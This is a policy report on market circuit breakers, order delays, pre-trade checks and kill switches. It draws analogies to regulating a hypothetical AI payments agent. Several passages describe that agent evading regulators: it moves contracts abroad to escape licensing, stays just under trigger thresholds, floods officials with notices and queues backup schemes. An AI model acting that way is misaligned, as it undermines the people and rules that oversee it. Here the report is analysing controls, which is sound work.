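| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

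The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in time. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon changed less from second to second than they had before the halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports similar results from a study of shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, selling pressure eased after the halts and prices became more informative. But the firms that supply prices to other traders were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one share.

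Both studies came from organisations with a stake in the answer, since exchanges designed the halts and run them. The evidence is also limited, because nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. Prices are usually most volatile in the first minutes of the day and then settle. Three of the four halts fell in those minutes, so some of the calm would have come anyway. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later, which could have affected prices too. The studies do show that the halting mechanism works and that buyers return afterwards, which was not certain after 1997.

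European data cover far more halts, but each affects a single instrument because EU exchanges have no market-wide breaker. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, an ESMA working paper, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) examined 8,896 halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt than before it, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, making trading more expensive. The halts did not seem to prevent prices from adjusting to new information.

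### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell now. If many traders do this, they push the price down to the threshold and cause the halt they expected. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors disagree about the future, and the optimists borrow money to buy shares from the pessimists. The optimists can normally sell gradually as prices fall, but they cannot sell during a halt, so they cut their holdings before it begins. This selling pushes prices down further and makes them more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

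China's new circuit breaker seemed to speed up selling in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the main index rose 2% the next day. The market was already under stress, so some of the fall would have happened without the rule. But the design gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly, because after the first pause a further fall of only two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The US thresholds of 1997 had the same weakness.

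An advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China in 2016 when it recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020, arguing that prices had continued below 7% once trading resumed and had then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. It added that on 11 March the index had fallen 6.07% without going on to 7%. This evidence is thin because a magnet effect should appear while prices approach a threshold, and on 16 March the approach lasted one second. On 9 and 12 March it lasted about five minutes and followed bad news overnight. Traders had much time to rush to sell only on 18 March, when prices slid for two hours before the halt.

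The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts rather than rushing to trade. Guillaumie and colleagues review studies of other countries, which had mixed results. In Taiwan, prices accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper one. Researchers also found a magnet effect in South Korea.

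The most careful test in their review, by Brogaard and Roshak, compares shares with a breaker to shares without one over the same period. This was possible because US single-share breakers began at different times for different groups of shares. A study that only compares prices before and after a halt can mislead, because if the breaker itself causes panic beforehand, the calm afterwards makes the breaker look successful. Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect, and extreme price moves were rarer and smaller in the shares with a breaker. Well-informed traders had apparently traded less as prices neared the limit, to avoid getting stuck.

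The results are consistent if traders' fear of a halt depends on its design. Waiting five or fifteen minutes costs most traders little, but losing the rest of the day can cost them a lot, especially if they have borrowed. The United States still closes the market for the day if the index falls 20%. The Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at that threshold because the index has never come near it under the present rules.

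### Every linked market has to stop

A halt on one exchange achieves little if traders move to another, but they do not always do so. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main exchange halted, trading in that share also largely stopped on smaller exchanges that were still open. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. Traders depended on the main exchange for a reliable price and preferred to wait for its auction. In the flash crash, by contrast, the NYSE slowed trading in only some shares, while automatic systems kept sending orders elsewhere. The safest arrangement is a rule that applies across exchanges, as US share exchanges have.

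Futures are harder to include because they have a different regulator and run on different systems. In March 2020, CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call that the NYSE had opened beforehand, then stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in these gaps, and all the trades stood. Options exchanges had also let some trades through after the halts, but they cancelled about 5,000 of them. A trade made a few seconds too late could therefore stand or be cancelled depending on whether it was in futures or options.

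The thresholds did not match either. At night, when US share exchanges were closed, E-mini prices could fall no more than 5%. Before three of the four halts, prices hit that limit and stayed there, although traders were willing to sell for less. When share trading opened in the morning, prices fell straight past 7%. A task force that included CME, the share exchanges and both regulators recommended two changes, which CME adopted in October 2020. The overnight limit for futures became 7%, and after a 7% or 13% halt, futures now reopen five minutes before shares, so that futures prices can guide the share auctions.

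The SEC and the CFTC did not have to merge to achieve this alignment. CME filed its own rules with its own regulator, and those rules followed the share market's timetable. But everyone involved was in one country and shared an interest in avoiding a disorderly crash. Cooperation across borders has been looser. Schapiro told the Senate in 2010 that some foreign regulators had linked their halts to American ones, while others halted individual shares on their own terms.

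### Trading through the night

Circuit breakers have to cover every hour of trading as well as every market, and US trading hours are getting longer. Five exchanges, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, planned to open overnight from 6 December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* (2026). The new session, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern, would extend their trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week. Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of all US share trading between April and June 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With so few buyers and sellers overnight, a single large order can move the price a long way.

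The exchanges and FINRA therefore proposed overnight price bands, which the SEC approved in 2026 after receiving no public comments. According to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026), the bands use two reference prices, the official 4 p.m. close and the last trade of normal size before 7:30 p.m. The ceiling is 20% above the higher price, and the floor is 20% below the lower one. If a share closes at $100 and rises to $110 by 7:30, it can trade overnight anywhere between $80 and $132, so it could fall 27% from its latest price without reaching the limit. The daytime band for large shares is usually 5%.

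The overnight bands block orders outside the range but, unlike the daytime bands, do not lead to a pause. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025), by MEMX, one of the exchanges that planned to open overnight, questioned whether halts would be useful alongside bands whose reference prices stay fixed. In MEMX's poll of its members, 74% wanted price bands during all trading hours. A pause works by giving buyers time to arrive, and few may be available at 3 a.m.

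An SEC notice describes the bands as temporary. The exchanges and FINRA, acting together as the LULD Plan Participants, told the SEC that overnight trading could begin without the bands, though they expected both to start on the same day. In the system that the Working Group described in 2021, the market-wide breaker does not start monitoring the S&P 500 until 9:30 a.m. Unless the exchanges have changed this, a general collapse at 2 a.m. would trigger the limits on individual shares and the 7% limit on futures, but no market-wide halt could occur until morning.

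### A halt for the payments agent

When the payments agent moves its shops' contracts to country B, no price changes suddenly. A legal circuit breaker would have to be triggered by some other measure, and country A has several options, though none is as good as a market index.

| Possible trigger | When A would know | How the agent could avoid it | Who else might set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies formed under one parent in a month | Weeks later, if B and C share their company registers | Form fewer companies, or use several parents | A property developer with a separate company for each building |
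| Notices that move customer contracts abroad | Before the move, if the law requires advance notice | Move the contracts in small batches | A firm that is merging or closing an office |
| Share of payments from A's shops handled by unlicensed firms | After the quarter's figures arrive | Move the business slowly | A foreign firm that wins customers with a better service |

The share of payments is closest to what A cares about, because it measures how much business has left the licensing system, whatever legal form the change took, but it is also the slowest measure. Contract notices arrive in time to prevent a move but reveal little about its purpose. A could combine the two by delaying any further transfers once, say, 20% of a licensed firm's payments had moved to unlicensed affiliates within a year, though an agent that knew the threshold would stop just below it.

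That raises the question, which exchanges also face, of whether to publish the thresholds. About half of the EU exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined disclosed them. Secrecy makes a threshold harder to exploit, but companies are entitled to know which filings the law will delay. Publication could also produce a magnet effect. If the agent expected a freeze, it might file everything at once, including transfers it would otherwise never make.

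False alarms would be common. Suppose that 10,000 groups of companies move contracts out of A each year, and 50 of them do it to escape a licence. A trigger that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly stops 5% of the others would halt 45 groups that were escaping the licence and about 500 that were not. A stock market can live with unnecessary halts because each one lasts fifteen minutes and ends by itself. New orders arrive during the pause, and the auction uses them to set a price. Waiting doesn't resolve a company's filing in the same way. An official has to read it, so the halt lasts as long as the queue of cases. With several hundred honest firms in that queue, a pause of a few days could easily grow to months.

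A pause could still help. In the first section's model, the agent takes one month to find a new gap and the government takes 18 months to close it, so a gap is open 95% of the time. If a three-month freeze delayed each new scheme, the time without an open gap would grow to four months, and the share would fall to 18/(18 + 4), or 82%. The benefit would be larger if officials used the freeze to find the gap and close it early, and smaller if the agent kept searching during the freeze, since a freeze on filings does not stop it from reading laws.

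The scope of the freeze matters as much as its length. Blocking new filings and transfers would leave existing arrangements in place, and A could easily lift the block after a mistake. Freezing the subsidiaries would disrupt the scheme more but would also trap money that belongs to the shops. The company that runs the agent would be responsible for stopping its software, just as trading firms must be able to switch off their own algorithms.

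None of the three countries could order a full halt alone. B's registry would keep accepting companies unless B's own law required it to stop, and B's government may welcome the fees. There would be no hidden circuit breaker either, because B's officials can register a company without waiting for a decision in A. The closest equivalent to the US market-wide rule would be an agreement in which all three countries adopted the same trigger and each froze its own filings when any of them reported a breach. The agent could then move to a fourth country, much as orders moved away from the NYSE in 2010.

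A has more control over its own shops. It could require a waiting period before the contract of any shop in A passes to a foreign payments company, and bar banks in A from sending the shop's money to that company until the period ends. Like Germany's 2012 cum-ex repair, this would work without cooperation from abroad. The agent's speed would not be a problem, because the waiting period would start before the transfer took effect. The rule would burden every foreign payments company that wanted to serve A, including those with no scheme.

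AI researchers use the term "circuit breaker" for a different kind of control. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou and colleagues train a model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so that the output breaks off. They also tried the method on agents that an attacker had told to take harmful actions. The method depends on the model's internal activity looking harmful when it acts, so it may not stop the payments agent, which fills in truthful forms.

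## Speed bumps: delaying orders to blunt the advantage of speed

A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay that an exchange puts on incoming orders. It applies all day, and most investors never notice it. Exchanges introduced speed bumps to protect outdated orders from latency arbitrage. A delay can make this practice unprofitable because only the first trader to arrive profits, whereas the profit from a legal gap rarely goes only to the first to exploit it.

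### Picking off an outdated price

Futures on the S&P 500 trade at CME, whose computers are near Chicago, while funds that hold the shares in the index trade on exchanges in New Jersey. When the futures price moves, everyone watching it knows the funds' prices must follow. Suppose the index stands at 6,000 and one share of a fund is worth a tenth of that, $600.00. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, is offering to sell 1,000 of the fund's shares at $600.01.

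1. The futures price rises by one point, so a fund share is now worth $600.10.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. Several other firms send orders to buy.
3. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The first is an order to buy, and its sender gets 1,000 shares at $600.01.
4. The market maker's cancellation arrives a few microseconds too late. The winner resells the shares near the new price for a profit of about $90, and the other firms get nothing.

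Nobody in this example has secret information. Better equipment would only partly protect the market maker. If it competes with five equally fast rivals, each of the six has the same chance of being first, so the market maker loses the shares five times out of six. It recovers the loss by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this trade between S&P 500 futures and a fund. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit on each stayed about the same. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed without reducing what it could earn. They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. Firms spent heavily on radio links and faster computers to compete for it, and investors gained nothing from that spending.

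### What the races cost

Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, because a failed order leaves no trace in the order book. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) also identified the losers by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts. The data contained 2.2 billion messages and covered the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

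Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random differences inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in a fifth of races. But races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

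The researchers estimated the cost to everyone else by dividing the profits from races by the value of all trading outside them. The result was 0.53 hundredths of a percent, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid just over 3 hundredths of a percent on average to trade immediately, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

The researchers also extrapolated to the world's share markets and estimated a total of roughly $5 billion a year. US judges have since quoted this as the amount investors lose. The scale is plausible, but the estimate is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, collected more than a decade ago. It also depends on what counts as a race. When the researchers allowed up to three milliseconds between the first message and the last, the share of volume in races doubled to 44%.

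### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues blamed the race for speed on the design of exchanges. As long as an exchange handles messages one at a time, somebody has to be first, however fast everyone becomes. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

In the example, the market maker could cancel its offer at any point before the auction. A rival that is 100 microseconds faster would have an advantage only if the futures price moved in the last 100 microseconds of the interval:

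100 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 0.1% of the time

Even then, the firms that wanted the cheap shares would have to outbid one another. The auction price would rise towards $600.10, and the market maker would receive most of the gain.

No major exchange has adopted the idea, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). One likely reason is that exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds, which would be worth less if speed stopped mattering.

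### IEX and its coil of cable

IEX, a US exchange that opened in 2016, trades continuously but delays every incoming order by about 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of cable. *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Walker, 2022), a federal appeals court ruling, explains how this delay protects some orders.

The coil alone would not change who comes first, because a market maker's cancellation has to pass through it too. But price data from other exchanges reaches IEX without going through the coil, and IEX's software uses it to predict when the best price for a share is about to change. Suppose an investor's order to buy at $10.00 is waiting on IEX while buyers elsewhere start to withdraw. A fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00. While this order is still in the coil, IEX lowers the investor's price to $9.99, so the fast trader's order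 arrives too late to get $10.00.

*Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a second appeals court ruling, states that data takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. A delay of 350 microseconds is therefore just long enough for data from the most distant exchange to arrive.

At first, IEX adjusted prices only for certain hidden orders. In 2020 the SEC let it do the same for a new type of visible order, D-Limit. IEX's data showed that its warning of a price change was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or 1.64 seconds, but 24% of trading in its visible orders took place in those moments. Trading during the warning therefore ran at about 3,400 times the average rate. In early 2020 the warning was on for longer, up to 0.125% of the time in March, but the share of trading during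 it was almost the same.

IEX remains fairly small. In the third quarter of 2026 it handled just over 4% of all US share trading and about 8.5% of the trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options.

### Delays for some orders only

In June 2019 another US exchange, Cboe EDGA, asked the SEC for permission to delay orders by up to four milliseconds. IEX delays every order, but EDGA wanted to delay only those that would trade immediately. Market makers would therefore be able to cancel their offers without waiting, while anyone trying to accept an offer would have to wait. A trading firm that supported the plan calculated that four milliseconds would offset the advantage of microwave links over ordinary fibre between Chicago and New Jersey. In its filing, EDGA cited IEX and NYSE American as exchanges that already had delays.

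Canada had tried a similar design since September 2015, when the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders that would trade at once.

| | IEX's D-Limit | Cboe EDGA (refused) | TSX Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 350 microseconds | Up to 4 milliseconds | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random |
| Orders delayed | All | Only those that would trade at once | Only those that would trade at once |
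| Who changes the waiting price | The exchange, by a published formula | The trader who posted it | The trader who posted it |

The main complaint about TSX Alpha concerned what traders call quote fading, which affects large orders. A pension fund that wants 3,000 shares may find 1,000 on offer at each of three exchanges, including Alpha, and send an order to each at the same moment. The orders at the other two exchanges trade immediately. A market maker on Alpha can see those trades and withdraw its 1,000 shares before the delayed third order gets through, so the fund has to buy the last 1,000 elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

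Most of the evidence comes from studies cited by the two sides in the EDGA dispute and summarised in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020). An Australian study found that fading rose by 46% on average and affected several exchanges, not just Alpha. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that opposed EDGA's plan, calculated that when big orders used up all the shares on offer at a price, traders on Alpha withdrew 70% to 80% of their quoted volume, compared with about 30% on exchanges with similar fees. A study by a Canadian regulator and the Bank of Canada found no effect on overall market quality, but one opponent of EDGA's plan pointed out that some investors, including large funds, had paid more.

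EDGA replied that trades on Alpha had become larger and that brokers who adapted to the delay could still fill their customers' orders. Each side chose the results that suited it, but the findings are compatible, because the average cost might hardly change if funds that split their orders paid more while other traders paid less. The random length of Alpha's delay probably made things worse for the funds. A broker can send its order to IEX 350 microseconds early so that it arrives at the same time as its orders to other exchanges, but it cannot plan for a delay of unknown length.

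The SEC rejected EDGA's plan in February 2020. EDGA had not shown how much latency arbitrage took place on its market. It had assumed without evidence that the arbitrageurs used microwave links while its market makers used fibre. It had also not justified delaying trades in every share, when the problem it described arose only in shares linked to futures prices in Chicago.

### The critics and the courts

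The SEC first ruled on a speed bump in 2016, when it approved IEX, and its decision depended on the meaning of "immediately". US rules generally stop exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they protect a displayed price only if a trader can accept it immediately. The SEC decided that a price could still qualify if the delay was too short to matter. It also warned that it would look closely at any delay that applied only to certain traders or orders.

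Citadel Securities has since sued over two of IEX's products and lost both times. In the first case, it argued that IEX's warning signal might be detecting ordinary bursts of trading, since a large purchase across all exchanges could set it off. Walker replied that hitting a two-millisecond window takes either incredible luck or equipment that very few firms have. That reply is incomplete, because a large purchase that sets off the signal will fall inside the window without anyone aiming for it. The SEC made a better point, that brokers can prevent this by sending their orders to IEX slightly early, and that many already do.

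The second case concerned options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares and similar securities but 1.5 million options, so when one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update thousands of option prices. On IEX Options, market makers can have the exchange cancel or reprice their outdated quotes. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that when the SEC approved the design in September 2025, it acknowledged that some market makers would benefit directly.

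Eugene Scalia, a lawyer for Citadel Securities, told the court that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). After the SEC's approval, the company had called the design a "quote-canceling scheme" that takes money from millions of investors (Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch despite “Citadel’ securities campaign* (2025)). The design does favour market makers, because IEX steps in when an outdated price would cost them money but not when it would earn them extra.

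Rosenbaum accepted that the rule treats market makers differently but held that this was not unfair. Market makers account for more than 99% of the orders and quotes waiting on options exchanges, and they have to keep offering prices. If they lose less to faster traders, they can offer better prices to everyone. Five of them had told the SEC that latency arbitrage was costly. One spent at least $10 million a year to reduce it, and another had left the business.

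The weak point in this argument is that nothing requires market makers to pass on their savings, as the SEC's own investor advocate had said about EDGA's plan. There were no trading data to show whether they would, because IEX Options had not yet opened. Both courts had to defer to the SEC on technical questions, so they decided that its approvals were reasonable, not that speed bumps improve markets. IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, and its first months of trading should provide better evidence.

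Another objection is that delays complicate the market. Opponents of EDGA's plan argued this, and also that the delay would give the fastest firms an unfair advantage, according to BloombergQuint's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump*. EDGA had planned to abolish or change about a dozen kinds of order to make the delay workable. A short fixed delay adds little complexity, because brokers already allow for the different distances to different exchanges. But coordinating a large order would become much harder if many of the 29 US securities exchanges had their own delays.

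The dispute would matter less if brokers could ignore IEX's prices. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule that protects the best displayed price for shares (Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). Options have a separate rule. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that more proposals to change the market rules could follow in early 2027.

### Why a delay would not remove the profit from a legal gap

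The fast trader in the first example makes $90 only by arriving first, but a company that uses a legal gap seldom has to be first. If ten payments companies move their contracts to country B, all ten avoid the cost of a licence, and the last to move saves as much each month as the first.

Suppose that the payments agent's scheme saves $50,000 a month and that country A needs 18 months to close the gap after learning of it. If A learns of the scheme on the day it starts, the company saves $900,000. If A requires two months' notice, the 18 months begin with the notice and the company can use the gap for only 16 of them, so it still saves $800,000. The delay matters much more if officials can use it to stop the scheme. With a response lag of L months, a waiting period of W months and a share p of schemes that officials block during the wait,

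share of the profit that remains = (1 − p) × (L − W) / L

With L at 18 and W at 2, companies keep 89% of the profit if officials block no schemes and 44% if officials block half of them.

Speed matters when a government announces that it will close a gap later. Companies then hurry to use the gap before it closes, just as US homeowners tried to prepay property tax in 2017. A waiting period longer than the time between announcement and closure would prevent this rush, because no new scheme could take effect before the gap closed.

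### Waiting periods in existing law

Merger control is a well-known example of a legal waiting period. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then normally wait another 30 days. After that, they can complete the merger unless the agencies get a court to block it. Congress introduced the system because a merger is hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff and factories.

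US exchanges must wait for an SEC decision whenever they want to change their own rules, including rules on speed bumps. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide and can extend this to 90, as Rosenbaum explains. It can take longer if it opens formal proceedings. It refused EDGA's plan 240 days after publishing it, and IEX waited about eight months for permission to delay options orders by 350 microseconds.

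This procedure has two features that would help a regulator facing an AI agent. First, the exchange must prove with evidence that its rule complies with the law. EDGA lost because its evidence was too weak, and the SEC did not have to prove that the delay would do harm. Second, the SEC publishes each proposal and invites comments. In the EDGA case, trading firms and investors who opposed the plan pointed out gaps in EDGA's data, which gave the SEC expert criticism at little cost.

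Tax and licensing authorities could adopt the first feature more easily than the second. Other payments companies in country A would have good reason to examine a competitor's plan, but publishing the plan would also show them how to copy it.

### A waiting period for the payments agent

The previous section suggested that A could delay the transfer of its shops' contracts and bar its banks from sending money to the new company in the meantime. The SEC's decisions suggest keeping such a rule narrow. EDGA's delay would have affected trades in every share all day, whereas IEX changes prices only in the rare moments when they are about to move. A could likewise require 60 days' notice only when a licensed payments company wants to hand its shops in A to an unlicensed company under the same ownership. The notice would show who owns the new company and whether it has a licence, so an official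 would not have to guess at the purpose.

The agent could still reduce the effect of the rule in several lawful ways:

- It could prepare five different schemes and give notice of all of them in January. By March all five would be ready, and whenever A closed one, the agent could start the next without waiting. A could prevent this by allowing each group of companies only one pending notice and letting permission expire if the group does not use it. US merger clearance, for example, expires after a year.
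- It could send more notices than officials can read. Twenty officials who each need a day per notice could handle about 840 in 60 days, and an agent could draft 1,000 in an afternoon. If silence counted as consent, as in merger control, the rest would go through unread. A filing fee or the limit of one pending notice would help.
- It could avoid a transfer altogether. The company in A could let its contracts expire, and the shops could sign new ones with the subsidiary in B. A would have to extend the rule to new contracts between its shops and companies related to their previous provider.

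If silence counted as refusal instead, unread notices would not harm A, but honest companies could wait indefinitely for approval. This default might be acceptable for a narrow rule with a few dozen notices a year. It would be much harder to defend for the 10,000 groups of companies in the previous section's example.

### Moving to a country without the delay

Traders who dislike IEX's delay can use other exchanges, which handle more than 90% of exchange trading in US shares. IEX can survive this because investors who want protection send it their orders. A country that delays new companies has less to offer in return, since most founders want to start quickly. If A made every new company wait 60 days, the agent would form its subsidiaries in B, and some honest founders would go there too.

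A delay on serving A's shops would be harder to avoid, because it would apply wherever the new company was registered. Most companies would accept a 60-day wait for customers who might stay for years. A small country would have less influence, because a foreign payments company might decide the country's shops were not worth the trouble.

In other schemes, A has no customer contract to delay. When a multinational moves a patent to a subsidiary in a tax haven, for example, its customers keep buying the same products from the same companies. But A controls its own tax, so it could refuse to let the company in A deduct the fees it pays for the patent until 60 days after the company reports the transfer, wherever the new owner is registered.

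## Pre-trade checks and kill switches: holding the firm responsible for its algorithm

Exchanges run circuit breakers and speed bumps, but regulators also require controls inside the firms that send the orders. A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches a venue. A kill switch cancels an algorithm's open orders and stops it from sending more. The firm's own computers apply the checks, so the regulator does not have to be as fast as the algorithm. But it must make sure that somebody is responsible for the checks and that the firm wants them to work.

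### The market access rule of 2010

Only members can send orders directly to a US exchange, so everyone else trades under a broker's identification code. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading clients use the code without passing their orders through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked access" when nobody checked the orders first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

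The rule that the SEC adopted that November ended naked access. Before an order leaves, the broker's systems must block it if

- it would take the client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order;
- the client or the broker is not allowed to make the trade.

These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had accepted their clients' assurances that they had suitable checks, and a client in a hurry has a reason to set its own limits too high. The SEC allowed a narrow exception for clients that are registered brokers and can apply a particular check better. Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

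The SEC also expected the rule to reduce regulatory arbitrage, because it replaced each exchange's own standard with a single standard for all exchanges. It estimated that about 1,375 brokers would have to build or upgrade systems, at a combined initial cost of $114 million, a quarter of what one broker lost in a single morning two years later.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

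The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked properly.

In July 2012 Knight added code for a new NYSE service. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete. A technician installed the update on seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

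From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg began working on customers' orders and kept buying and selling after those orders were complete. It made four million trades for 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the program kept running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

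Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

The SEC found that Knight checked orders entering the program but had too few checks on those leaving it. Comparing the two would have exposed the problem. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

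Knight had missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Many of the simulated regulator's patches in SocioHack were similarly narrow.

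Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC (2013)). The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the accident. Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate, but because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. So the certificate did little to reveal missing controls, and the SEC acted only after the loss. Still, the technical idea behind the rule looks sound, because an automatic limit on that one account would have prevented most of the damage.

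### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The firm had many working checks at the time. The table shows what happened to the order as it passed through the firm's systems, using figures from the *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision by the British regulator, the FCA.

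| Stage | Value of orders still active |
|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | $444 billion |
| Two blocks that a trader cannot override stop part of it | $196 billion |
| The trader overrides the remaining warnings and confirms the total | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocks seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Further checks suspend 242 orders during trading | about $26 billion |
| The trader cancels the rest after 14 minutes | $1.4 billion already sold |

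The automatic checks stopped about 94% of the order. The trader cancelled most of the rest, but by then Citigroup had sold 24 times as much as intended. Share indices in several European countries fell sharply for a few minutes at the same time, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The warnings failed because they were easy to dismiss. A single window listed 711 of them but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could override all the optional ones without scrolling down. The team that normally watched such trades was short of staff and had handed the job to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk passed on none of the 284 alerts it received. A separate monitoring team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, then waited four hours before following up.

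Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. London limited each order within a basket to $2 billion, which the FCA considered far too high to be useful. Citigroup had also loosened another limit when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not properly reviewed it since. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its guidance for brokers, recommends checking that temporary increases in credit limits end on time.

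The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million for failings that included breaking the regulator's rules on algorithmic trading (PRA's *Final Notice* (2024)).

### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

European law regulates a trading algorithm at every stage, while the American rule focuses on the point when an order leaves the broker. The main European text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU.

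Before using a new trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and have its use authorised by a person chosen by senior management. It must also set limits in advance on how many instruments the algorithm trades, on how many venues, and at what prices and values. The firm must record who made each later change to the software, who approved it and when.

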